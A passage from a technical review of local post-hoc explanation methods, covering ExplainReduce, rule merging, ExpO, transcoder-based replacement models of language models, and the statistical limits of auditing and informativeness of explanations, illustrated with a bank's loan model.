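| LEMON, tested by Shrestha and colleagues | Sampling | Three models on each of five tables | New samples from LEMON's own distribution | Same six widths for both methods |
| GLIME, by Tan and colleagues | Sampling | Two networks, 100 images | Different neighbourhoods for LIME and GLIME-Gauss | Same values, but σ means different things in LIME and GLIME-Gauss |
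| Green LIME, by Stadler and colleagues | Sampling | One polynomial | A grid over the whole range, apparently without weights | Same widths, tuned by running LIME |
| ABLE, by Khadka and colleagues | Sampling, with a logistic surrogate | Three networks on each of six tables | Each method's own neighbourhood | Radius tuned for ABLE; no tuning reported for the others |
| HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues | Surrogate | Same as for LEMON | Same as for LEMON | Same six widths for all methods |
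| Neural trees, by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Surrogate | One network design on eight tables | Perturbed samples around the instance, unweighted | Same sampling procedure for all three surrogates; no comparison across widths |

None of these studies set out to measure global fidelity. Green LIME's errors may happen to cover the whole range, but only for a single polynomial. HF-LIME's widest setting does not measure global fidelity because its samples spread far beyond the data, while global fidelity concerns the inputs that occur in practice. The bank could measure global fidelity with little computation by running the black box once on its past applications and comparing the outputs with those of each applicant's surrogate.

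This omission matters most for the flexible surrogates. A straight line fitted near one applicant can describe the whole model only if the model is nearly linear, so the line's global score would often be poor. A flexible surrogate could do well on both scores, as the two-piece surrogate for x² shows. It is unknown whether HF-LIME or the neural tree does so on real data.

Scores from different papers cannot replace a direct comparison, even when the papers use the same dataset and a similar black box. For a neural network trained on the Covertype data, LIME's R-squared was 0.026 in Khadka and colleagues' study and 0.362 in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's. This difference of 0.336 between two scores for the same method is larger than the 0.27 improvement of the neural tree over the linear surrogate on the same data.

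## Experiments that build a global account from local surrogates

Several local surrogates together can describe a model that no single one can. For example, the two-piece surrogate for x² in the previous section has an R-squared of 0.94 only if the reader uses the rising line for positive inputs and the falling line for negative ones.

More features make this harder. Suppose the bank's model added up four such curves, one per feature. Splitting each feature's range in half would give 2⁴ = 16 regions, and a linear surrogate for each would again reach 0.94. With ten features, the same approach would take 1,024 surrogates. A few surrogates can describe a model with many features only if the model behaves in a few distinct ways, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models do.

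### Choosing five surrogates from 500

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start from the observation that similar instances often have similar local surrogates, so most of a large collection is redundant. Their method works in three steps:

1. **Generate.** A local method such as LIME, SHAP or SmoothGrad produces a surrogate for each of many instances, by default 500 chosen at random.
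2. **Select.** The program computes the loss L<sub>ij</sub> of every surrogate i on every instance j, then picks a small set S of k surrogates, called proxies.
3. **Assign.** Each instance gets the proxy with the lowest loss on it.

The loss is the squared error for regression and a distance between predicted probabilities for classification. Two quantities guide the selection:

$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{j : \min_{i\in S} L_{ij} \le \varepsilon\bigr\}\Bigr|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{i\in S} L_{ij}$$

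The first is coverage, the share of instances that at least one proxy fits to within a tolerance ε. The second is the average loss, which the paper calls fidelity even though a lower value is better. The user can maximise coverage, minimise the loss, or give equal weight to coverage and the relative fall in loss.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one proxy at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. For k = 5, this guarantees at least 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the best possible coverage. In a test with 100 LIME explanations on each of four datasets, it averaged 97% to 99% of that maximum. The best five proxies covered only 80% to 87% of instances, leaving 13% to 20% with no proxy within the tolerance.

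The main experiments used twelve datasets, with black boxes that included random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. On most datasets, five proxies chosen for low loss did about as well on new inputs as all 500 local surrogates, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little improvement.

Five surrogates can outperform the 500 they were selected from. With the full set, a new input gets the surrogate fitted to the nearest training instance, which may extrapolate badly even over a short distance. Selection favours surrogates that fit many instances, so it tends to keep the least local ones. The comparison does not show how good either set is, since five surrogates can match 500 that fit new inputs poorly.

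The method saves the reader effort but does not reduce the computation required. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples per surrogate, generating 500 surrogates takes 2.5 million queries to the black box.

Seppäläinen and colleagues also tested the method on four clusters of points, each generated with its own known linear rule, and asked for four proxies. The proxies' coefficients were close to those of the true rules, and the method assigned most test points to the right proxy. This shows that the method can recover separate rules when they exist and the user knows how many to ask for.

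### Choosing a surrogate after seeing the prediction

The assignment step uses the black box's output for each instance, which can make a collection of proxies look better than it is. Suppose the outputs are noise, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the five proxies are constants at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Every output lies within 0.2 of a constant, so assigning each instance to the closest one gives an R-squared of 0.96, even though the proxies contain no information about how the features affect the output.

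The problem becomes clear on new inputs, because Seppäläinen and colleagues give each one the proxy of the nearest training instance without looking at the black box's output. In the noise example, this choice would be no better than random, and the R-squared would fall to about −0.96. Most of their fidelity results are for new inputs and so avoid the problem, but they report coverage on the training data, where it applies.

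Proxies can do much worse on new inputs than on the training data. In the small test with 100 LIME explanations, the best five proxies for QM9, a dataset of small molecules, had an average loss of 0.48 on the training data and 1.18 on new inputs. If the outputs had a variance of about 1, always predicting their average would have given a lower loss on the new inputs. But for a random forest that classifies particle jets, the loss was 0.02 or less on both.

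The same gap helps explain a puzzling result for Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. A single sparse linear model predicted the black box's output on new inputs with a lower loss than even the full sets of local surrogates, yet it covered only about 60% of the training instances, fewer than the local sets did. The assignment step can't raise a single model's coverage, because there are no other models to choose from.

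### Covering features instead of predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method for choosing which explanations to show a user is called submodular pick. With w<sub>ij</sub> as the weight of feature j in explanation i, it scores a set V of explanations as

$$c(V) = \sum_j I_j \cdot \bigl[\text{some explanation in } V \text{ uses feature } j\bigr], \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |w_{ij}|}.$$

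The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and I<sub>j</sub> measures the importance of feature j across all explanations. The program again adds one explanation at a time.

A feature counts as covered once it appears in one explanation, whatever the sign of its coefficient. For x², an explanation with a slope of 1 covers the only feature, so adding one with a slope of −1 doesn't increase coverage. The user could see a single rising line and conclude that increasing x always raises the output. ExplainReduce would choose one rising and one falling line, because the rising line predicts badly where x is negative.

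Seppäläinen and colleagues report that their balanced version matched or beat submodular pick on every dataset where they could compare the two. However, the balanced version optimises loss and coverage, whereas submodular pick was not designed to predict the output for other inputs. It shows a user which features to look at, but not where each explanation applies.

### Merging local rules

Some local methods, such as LORE, return rules rather than weights. LORE trains a small decision tree on inputs near the instance and extracts a rule such as "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse the loan". Rules seem easier to combine than linear surrogates because a rule includes the conditions under which it applies and a linear surrogate does not.

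*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) set out an early plan for building a global explanation from local ones. The plan is to group similar local explanations step by step into a hierarchy, then search it for a collection that covers all the original explanations while balancing fidelity against the number and size of the rules. Setzu and colleagues' GLocalX (2021) is similar. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes it as a hierarchical aggregation of similar local explanations.

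Merging rules can produce a rule that no local explanation contained. If one rule refuses clerks with incomes up to 900 and another refuses clerks with incomes up to 1,100 who have debts, the merged rule might refuse all clerks with incomes up to 1,100. It is shorter than the pair, but wrong if the model accepts clerks without debts at 1,000. *CFIRE* (2025) limits this risk by drawing the smallest box that contains the examples behind each rule, using only the features the local explanations picked out.

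In Seppäläinen and colleagues' comparison, ExplainReduce performed about as well as GLocalX, which did slightly better on one dataset of telescope readings. ExplainReduce took seconds to select its proxies, while GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds. But the original LORE rules were weak predictors, and a handful of them did as well on new inputs as the full set. Seppäläinen and colleagues accept that the test is weak evidence about which method combines rules better.

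### A single short rule set

A single global surrogate avoids having to match inputs to surrogates. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, extract one from a forest or a set of boosted trees. Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes a candidate rule. They discard rules that are too long, are too inaccurate or apply too rarely. They pass the rest to a solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user states what a solution must satisfy and what it should optimise. An input that no rule covers gets the most common label in the training data.

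The rule sets are very small; for random forests trained on Adult, the solver chose an average of 1.4 rules from 8,180 candidates. The table compares the results for forests with those of RuleFit, a method that combines many rules in a sparse linear model. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the forest give the same label, and the F1 score is for one of the labels.

| Dataset | Short set: rules | Agreement | F1 | RuleFit: rules | Agreement | F1 |
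|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 358 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Credit card default | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 110 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Heart disease | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 425 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Chess endgames | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 276 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Party from voting record | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 301 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On Adult, the short rule set agreed with the forest 87% of the time, but a surrogate that always predicted a low income would have agreed about 82% of the time. This is because the published precision and recall imply that the forest predicts a high income for only about 18% of people. The rule set found only a third of those people.

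The chess and voting results are worse than they look, because the surrogate gave every input the same label. Recall was 1.00 on both and precision equalled agreement, which can happen only in that case. The surrogate probably did this because the rule and the default label named the same class, so it made no difference whether the rule applied. The forests for two other datasets, on kidney disease and radar signals, show the same pattern. So in four of the 14 datasets, the rule looks like an explanation but does not distinguish between inputs.

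Takemura and Inoue chose rules for their accuracy and coverage on the true labels. They note that selecting for agreement with the forest might improve the fidelity scores, so these results may not be the best that short rule sets can do. But RuleFit used between 110 and 425 terms to reach its higher scores in the table, which is too many for a person to keep in mind.

### Knowing which surrogate applies

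Five linear surrogates for the bank's four features contain 25 numbers, including the intercepts. They are far easier to read than 500 surrogates with 2,500 numbers, and may be enough for a model with a few regimes. But they are of little use to the regulator without a rule for deciding which surrogate applies to whom. In the curve example, for instance, one line predicts 0.33 at x = 0.5 and the other predicts −0.67.

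ExplainReduce provides this rule only as a list of training instances and their proxies. If one proxy gave income a large weight and another gave it none, the regulator would want to know that the first applies to long credit histories and the second to short ones. She would have to work this out from the list or fit another surrogate to it, such as a small tree, which could introduce its own mistakes. Seppäläinen and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it does not account for where in the data each proxy applies. They suggest combining it with a map on which instances that share a proxy form continuous regions.

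The list may also be arbitrary for many people. Several surrogates often fit the same instance almost equally well, and the program assigns the one with the lowest loss, even if the difference is tiny. Two applicants with nearly identical files could get proxies that give different reasons, although both proxies fit both applicants. Rule sets have a similar problem, since several rules with different conclusions can apply to one input. For LORE's rules, Seppäläinen and colleagues used the most accurate rule that applied.

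Making the surrogates more local reduces the error of each but increases the number of surrogates and boundaries between them. If the surrogates are built from a fixed set of real data, greater locality also raises the disjointedness factor, which increases the risk of overfitting.

### Training the black box to be locally simple

The methods so far accept the black box as it is, whereas the training penalty of Plumb and colleagues changes it. Their method, ExpO, adds the penalty R to the usual training loss:

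$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\text{loss}(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\,R(f, x_i)\Bigr], \qquad R(f,x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j) - \beta_i \cdot x'_j\bigr)^2$$

For each training point x<sub>i</sub>, the program draws m neighbours x′<sub>j</sub>, fits a linear surrogate with coefficients β<sub>i</sub> to the network's current outputs, and uses the surrogate's mean squared error as the penalty. Training adjusts the network to predict well and to be nearly linear around each point, and the weight γ sets the balance.

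The table shows the effect on six regression datasets. All features and outcomes have a variance of 1, and the local error is the mean squared error of LIME's surrogates near new instances.

| Dataset | Prediction error: normal | With penalty | Local error: normal | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
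| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

The local error fell by 28% to 92%. On a medical dataset used to predict deaths in hospital, it fell from 0.182 to 0.051, and accuracy was 83.4% instead of 83.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

The wine explanations show how the penalty can narrow the gap between local and global accounts. Plumb and colleagues publish LIME's coefficients for five wines. For the normal network, the coefficient for sulphates ranges from 0.13 to 0.38. For the penalised network, it ranges from 0.16 to 0.18, and the coefficient for alcohol is 0.30 for all five wines. LIME's default sampling makes its explanations somewhat alike, but these surrogates also fitted closely near each wine. The penalised network therefore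 seems almost linear across the data, so one explanation nearly describes the whole network.

This did not reduce accuracy, because the curves in the normal network were not helping it to predict, but that won't always be true. On a breast cancer dataset, the researchers deliberately set γ too high, which cut the local error from 0.1 to 0.0035 but made the network less accurate.

The penalty also does not guarantee a simple global account. The best linear fit to x² around any point has a mean squared error of 2σ⁴ when the inputs are sampled with normal noise of standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.0002 everywhere on the curve, although the slope changes from −2 to 2 across the range. At σ = 0.5, the width that Plumb and colleagues used in training, the penalty is 625 times as large. A wider neighbourhood pushes the network towards being linear overall, while a narrow one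 allows it to curve gradually.

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants tried to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time. The 54 whose results counted needed 8.00 steps on average with the penalised network and 11.45 with the normal one. Because they saw a new explanation after each change, the study supports the value of local fidelity but does not test whether anyone understood the whole model. The approach also has to be applied when the black box is trained, so a regulator who receives a finished model cannot use it.

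### Replacement models for language models

Researchers have built surrogates for parts of a language model rather than only for its inputs and outputs. A language model is a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. The MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

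In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network with millions of units called features. It is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a hundred or so features active for each token (a word or part of a word). Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a sport". Swapping the original model's MLPs for these features gives a replacement model, which is a global surrogate because the same features apply to every prompt.

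The replacement model is only a partial copy of the original. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With this transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had removed prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or its confidence was above 80%, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Small errors in early layers also change the inputs to later layers, and these errors can grow there.

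To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values the original model used on that prompt. Then, at each layer and token, they add a correction equal to the transcoder's error. The resulting model reproduces every output of the original exactly, but only for that prompt.

The corrections would produce an exact match for any transcoder, however poor, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Similarly, a correction of −0.083 makes the flat surrogate for x² exact at x = 0.5 but leaves its slope at 0, when the true slope there is 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms, and they compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate only near one point.

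To test the mechanisms, the researchers drew a graph from each local replacement model showing how strongly its features influence one another. When they switched a feature off in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. They also made the same changes in both models and found that, one layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. That is the error expected if the predicted effects were the right size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the true ones (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

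Each graph explains one token of one response. Even after the program removes less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and the researchers group the nodes by hand. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the important influence the features account for. On one prompt, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70.

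Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts. The transcoder's weights give every pair of features a fixed connection, but many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of these, but it also promoted some connections with tiny weights. The clearest global picture came from a narrow task, adding two numbers below 100. The researchers kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

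### Replacement models since 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, and later work has extended it to other models. Much of this work reports a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that can be traced to the prompt through features rather than error corrections. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) distributes active features more flexibly across layers, which raised the score from 0.577 to 0.617 with the same number of features per token. The two papers use different models and prompts, so their scores do not show which transcoder is better.

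A replacement score also does not measure whether the replacement model behaves like the original when it runs without corrections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, separate from replacement, which means how closely the whole replacement model matches the original's predictions. The paper argues for judging replacement because the replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. The paper's corrections are trained partly on the difference between the two models' predictions.

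How closely a whole replacement model matches the original varies with the task. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], without corrections. In side-by-side comparisons for ten prompts, the images kept their composition and style but lost fine detail such as textures and small objects. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases.

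That figure is much higher than the 50% in *Circuit Tracing*, but it comes from prompts for a few memory tasks, while Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easy tokens. A set of similar prompts is also a neighbourhood, larger than a single prompt but far smaller than the model's full range of possible inputs, so high agreement there does not show how well the replacement would do on other text.

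## What a local explanation tells a reader or an auditor about the rest of the model

Suppose the bank explains its refusal by telling the applicant that the model refuses every application identical to hers. The explanation has zero error, but she learns nothing beyond the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, use this extreme case to motivate a measure of how much of the data an explanation covers.

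They treat a local explanation as a pair: a surrogate g<sub>x</sub> and a region R<sub>x</sub> around the instance in which the surrogate is supposed to match the black box. The local mass is the probability that a random real input x′ falls in that region:

$$\Lambda(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

If the region contains only the applicant herself, the local mass is practically zero. Suppose instead the region covers a fifth of all applicants on each of the four features, and the features are independent. The local mass is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so about 8 of the bank's last 5,000 applicants fall inside it.

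A reader needs the local mass to tell how widely a claim applies. Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem, for example, sets no upper or lower limit on the local mass of the neighbourhood where a surrogate fails. A larger local mass is not always better, because a surrogate for a region that covers every input would have to replace the whole model.

### What an auditor can check

The applicant may have good reason to distrust the bank's explanation, because the bank controls both the model and the settings of the explanation method. In the earlier example of a linear model, changing LIME's kernel width alone reversed the sign of the income coefficient, and a bank could pick whichever width suited it.

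Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling the explanations they receive. Their auditor might be a regulator or a campaign group that collects letters from applicants. It has a random sample of real applications, with the model's decision and explanation for each, including the region the explanation covers. It cannot inspect the model or submit its own applications.

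The auditor can test an explanation by finding other applicants inside its region and comparing the decisions they got with the ones the surrogate predicts. The share of wrong predictions is an estimate of the local loss:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

To grade the bank as a whole, the auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the explainability loss, which is the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ:

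$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer the explainability loss to an average because an average hides how the errors are distributed. The average local loss is 2% whether every explanation has a loss of 2% or one in 20 has a loss of 40% and the rest have none. With the threshold γ set at 20%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 5% in the second.

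Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe passing this audit as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be trustworthy, because a surrogate could predict decisions well across its region and still mislead the applicant in some other way.

### Why small regions make auditing expensive

The auditor can test an explanation only with applicants who fall in its region, and a sample of n applications contains about n times the local mass of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple algorithm that audits one part of the sample using the rest. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of applications it needs grows as

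$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

where λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation. The two tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂, set how far the auditor may misjudge the threshold and the share of bad explanations.

Suppose the auditor sets γ at 20%, ε₁ at 0.5 and ε₂ at 0.05, and wants 95% confidence. The auditor's estimate may then be at most 5 percentage points below the share of explanations with a local loss of 30% or more, and at most 5 points above the share with a loss of 10% or more. With the paper's constants, the algorithm audits about 134,000 explanations and needs about 560 other applicants in the region of each. The table shows the average number of applications needed to find 560 in one region that covers a fifth of applicants on each feature.

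| Independent features | Local mass | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 350,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 5.5 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The constants are conservative, but better statistics would not make the audit practical. Even if 30 applicants per region were enough, the ten-feature case would require about 290 million applications. Real features are usually correlated, so a region around a typical applicant tends to contain more people and a region around an unusual one fewer.

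Pooling a little evidence from each of many regions does not always solve this problem. Suppose half the explanations at one bank have a local loss of 20% and the other half have none, while every explanation at a second bank has a loss of 10%. If an explanation fails when its loss exceeds 15%, half the explanations fail at the first bank and none at the second. An auditor who can test each explanation on only one other applicant will find disagreement in 10% of tests at both banks, however many explanations it tests. With two applicants per explanation, the auditor could tell the banks apart, because both tests would show disagreement for 2% of explanations at the first bank and 1% at the second.

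Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this idea to build cases in which even several tests per region reveal nothing. They prove that, for any method of auditing, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of applications is at most

$$\frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}}.$$

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and both must be below 1/48. If ε is 0.01 and the local mass is one in a million, about 12,800 applications are too few. Dividing the local mass by ten multiplies that number by about eight.

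At the same tolerances, with γ at 20%, the algorithm would need about 1.6 trillion applications. In both results, the number of applications needed rises almost in inverse proportion as the local mass falls, but the two results give vastly different numbers for a particular audit. The lower bound also describes a worst case. The explanations in its proof predict acceptance for everyone, including people the model refused, and an auditor would notice that straight away. The theorem does not cover a bank whose explanations must at least match the decisions they explain.

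### How small are the regions in practice?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which an accurate explanation can apply only to a tiny region. All the data lie on three concentric spheres with radii close to 1, and the model accepts inputs on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. For an instance on the outer sphere, the explanation is a linear classifier that applies within a ball around it. They prove that either its local loss is at least 1/6 or its local mass is at most 3<sup>1−d</sup>, where d is the number of features. The limit on local mass is one in 27 with four features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

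The spacing of the spheres depends on the number of features, so the example shows what can happen, not what usually happens. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that a map of important pixels is so specific to one picture that it would hardly apply to any other. This is plausible, but they did not measure the local mass of any explanation on real data.

LIME's default explanations of tables may have the opposite problem, because the samples cover the whole feature space. If the bank claimed that such an explanation held wherever LIME had sampled, the region would be large and the audit would take little work, but the surrogate would often fail the audit. LIME also doesn't specify a region, so the auditor would first have to get the bank to commit to one. The Anchors method does specify a region, using a rule such as "income below 30,000 and history under three years", and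 is designed to make that region as large as possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider its explanations auditable on tables with few features.

They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, but do not specify what kind. An auditor allowed to submit its own applications could place 560 of them inside any region, however small its local mass. These would have to resemble real applications, because the local loss concerns real applicants.

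### When an explanation rules anything out

An auditor has to determine whether an explanation is true, but even a reader who trusts the bank completely may learn almost nothing about the model from a true explanation. Günther, Szabados, Bhattacharjee, von Luxburg and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by asking which models the reader can rule out.

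The reader starts with a set 𝓕 of functions that the black box could be, given what she knows about it. For example, she might know that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. The prediction and the explanation each narrow this set:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ has the same explanation at } x_0 \text{ as } f\}$$

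Here x₀ is the instance. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the second set has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than the first, meaning that it is less able to fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal F}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

The x<sub>i</sub> are n random inputs, and each label σ<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative, because it leaves the set unchanged.

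Suppose the reader knows that the model is a straight line on [−1, 1] with a slope between −1 and 1, and that its output at zero is 0. For one input x drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and given a random label, the best-fitting line scores |x|, which averages 0.5. If the explanation gives the slope, only one line remains, and its average score is 0 because the label is random. The drop from 0.5 to 0 shows that the explanation is informative.

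Now suppose she knows only that the model is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove that its gradient at the instance is then uninformative. The argument runs as follows:

1. Draw n random inputs and labels, and take a function with the right prediction at x₀ that fits the labels as well as possible.
2. With probability 1, none of the inputs is exactly x₀, so there is a small gap around x₀ that contains none of them.
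3. Inside the gap, bend the function so that it has the reported gradient at x₀.
4. The function still fits all n labels as well as it did before, so learning the gradient has not reduced the complexity.

This works because there is no limit to how sharply a differentiable function can bend. The same problem arises for almost straight functions if they can have tiny, steep ripples, like the earlier x − 0.05 sin(50x).

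### Conditions that make gradients informative

The argument fails if there is a limit, β, on how fast the model's slope can change. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative if the reader knows both β and the steepest slope the model can have; knowing only the steepest slope is not enough.

To see how much difference β makes, suppose the model's output at x = 0 is 0 and its slope is always between −1 and 1. Before the explanation, the output at x = 0.5 could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The bank then reports that the slope at x = 0 is zero.

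| Limit on how fast the slope changes (β) | Possible outputs at x = 0.5 after the explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 to 0.125 |
| 10 | −0.45 to 0.45 |
| No limit | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The explanation counts as informative in the first three rows, but in the third the reader learns very little, because the definition distinguishes only between some information and none. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that practical advice would require a measure of how much information an explanation gives, and they do not know which values of β would make explanations useful.

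SHAP follows the same pattern, even though it uses the model's behaviour far from the instance. A SHAP explanation is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. It depends only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the instance. A deep enough tree can fit any random sample with leaves so small that they avoid all those inputs. If the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative once the sample size n is large enough.

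### Stating where the explanation holds

If the reader knows very little about the black box, the bank can add the missing information to the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one with a radius r and a number δ. Within distance r of the instance, the explanations of any two inputs differ by no more than δ times the distance between the inputs. If the explanation is a gradient, this limits how fast the slope can change near the applicant. If the bank guaranteed a δ of 1 up to a distance of 0.5, the second row of the table would apply to the reader. Locally stable gradients are informative for any differentiable model with a known maximum slope.

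Günther and colleagues call an anchor perfect if everyone covered by its rule gets the same decision as the applicant. They prove that a perfect anchor with positive local mass is informative even if the model could be a tree of any depth, because the reader knows the decision for a whole group of people.

Stating the region where an explanation holds helps only if the statement is true. A reader who doubts the bank needs someone to check it, and the auditing results show how hard that is to do with only decisions and explanations. A larger region is more useful to the reader and easier to audit, but a simple surrogate has more difficulty matching the model throughout it.

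### Is an uninformative explanation useless to one applicant?

Günther and colleagues aim to assess explanation algorithms rather than single explanations. They anticipate the objection that someone who asks about a single decision may not care how the model treats other people. They reply that explanations are hard to judge in isolation, and that the methods themselves probe the model at other inputs.

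For gradients, their result matters even to an applicant who cares only about her own case. If she asks what would happen with 1,000 dollars more income, she is asking about the model's output at another input. The model's slope at her exact income does not answer that question unless there is some limit on how quickly the slope can change.

Suppose the bank tells a loan applicant that the model would have accepted the same application with 5,000 dollars more income. This counterfactual explanation tells her one way to get the loan. Günther and colleagues call it a weak counterfactual, because it gives the decision for one other input and guarantees nothing about the inputs in between. It is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function or a decision tree of any depth, since such a model can match one more decision and still fit random labels just as well.

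The definition also rejects some explanations that would help a reader predict other decisions. Suppose an anchor covers 10% of applicants, and the model refuses 99% of those it covers. If the model could be a tree of any depth, this anchor is uninformative, because all n random inputs could fall among the exceptions. But a reader can still predict a refusal for a new applicant the anchor covers, with a 99% chance of being right. Rademacher complexity depends on which labels the remaining functions can fit, not on how often a prediction based on the explanation would be right.

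Günther and colleagues also state that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative when combined. This is true of gradients but not of imperfect anchors. Suppose one anchor covers 20% of applicants, of whom the model refuses half, and a second lies inside it and covers 12.5%, of whom the model refuses 80%. Both groups contain the same refused applicants, 10% of the total. The two anchors are therefore informative together, because they show that the model accepts everyone covered by the first but not the second.

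An explanation that fails the test can therefore still be useful for a single decision. The negative results matter most to readers who know almost nothing about the model and want to generalise from an explanation.

### The legal argument

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and they believe this applies to the AI Act in particular. They think the explanations would need additional information, such as an assurance from the developer that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

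Some of the same researchers had argued against relying on such methods before the Act became law. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) combine legal, philosophical and technical arguments about laws often read as requiring developers to "explain" their algorithms. In an adversarial context, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as the bank and the refused applicant do. According to a post about the paper on the research blog Machine Learning for Science (2022), developers can choose the settings of the explanation method, so a plausible explanation may make a decision harder to contest. A test can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the prediction, according to the post, and would miss subtler deception.

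The 2025 paper adds that explanations can fail to inform even when the bank is honest. But its theorems do not settle what Article 86 requires. An applicant could receive the main elements of a decision without learning how the model treats other people, and a court might accept a counterfactual that fails the test of informativeness. The theorems are a stronger objection to a regulator using local explanations to certify the whole model.

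### How business researchers used local explanations

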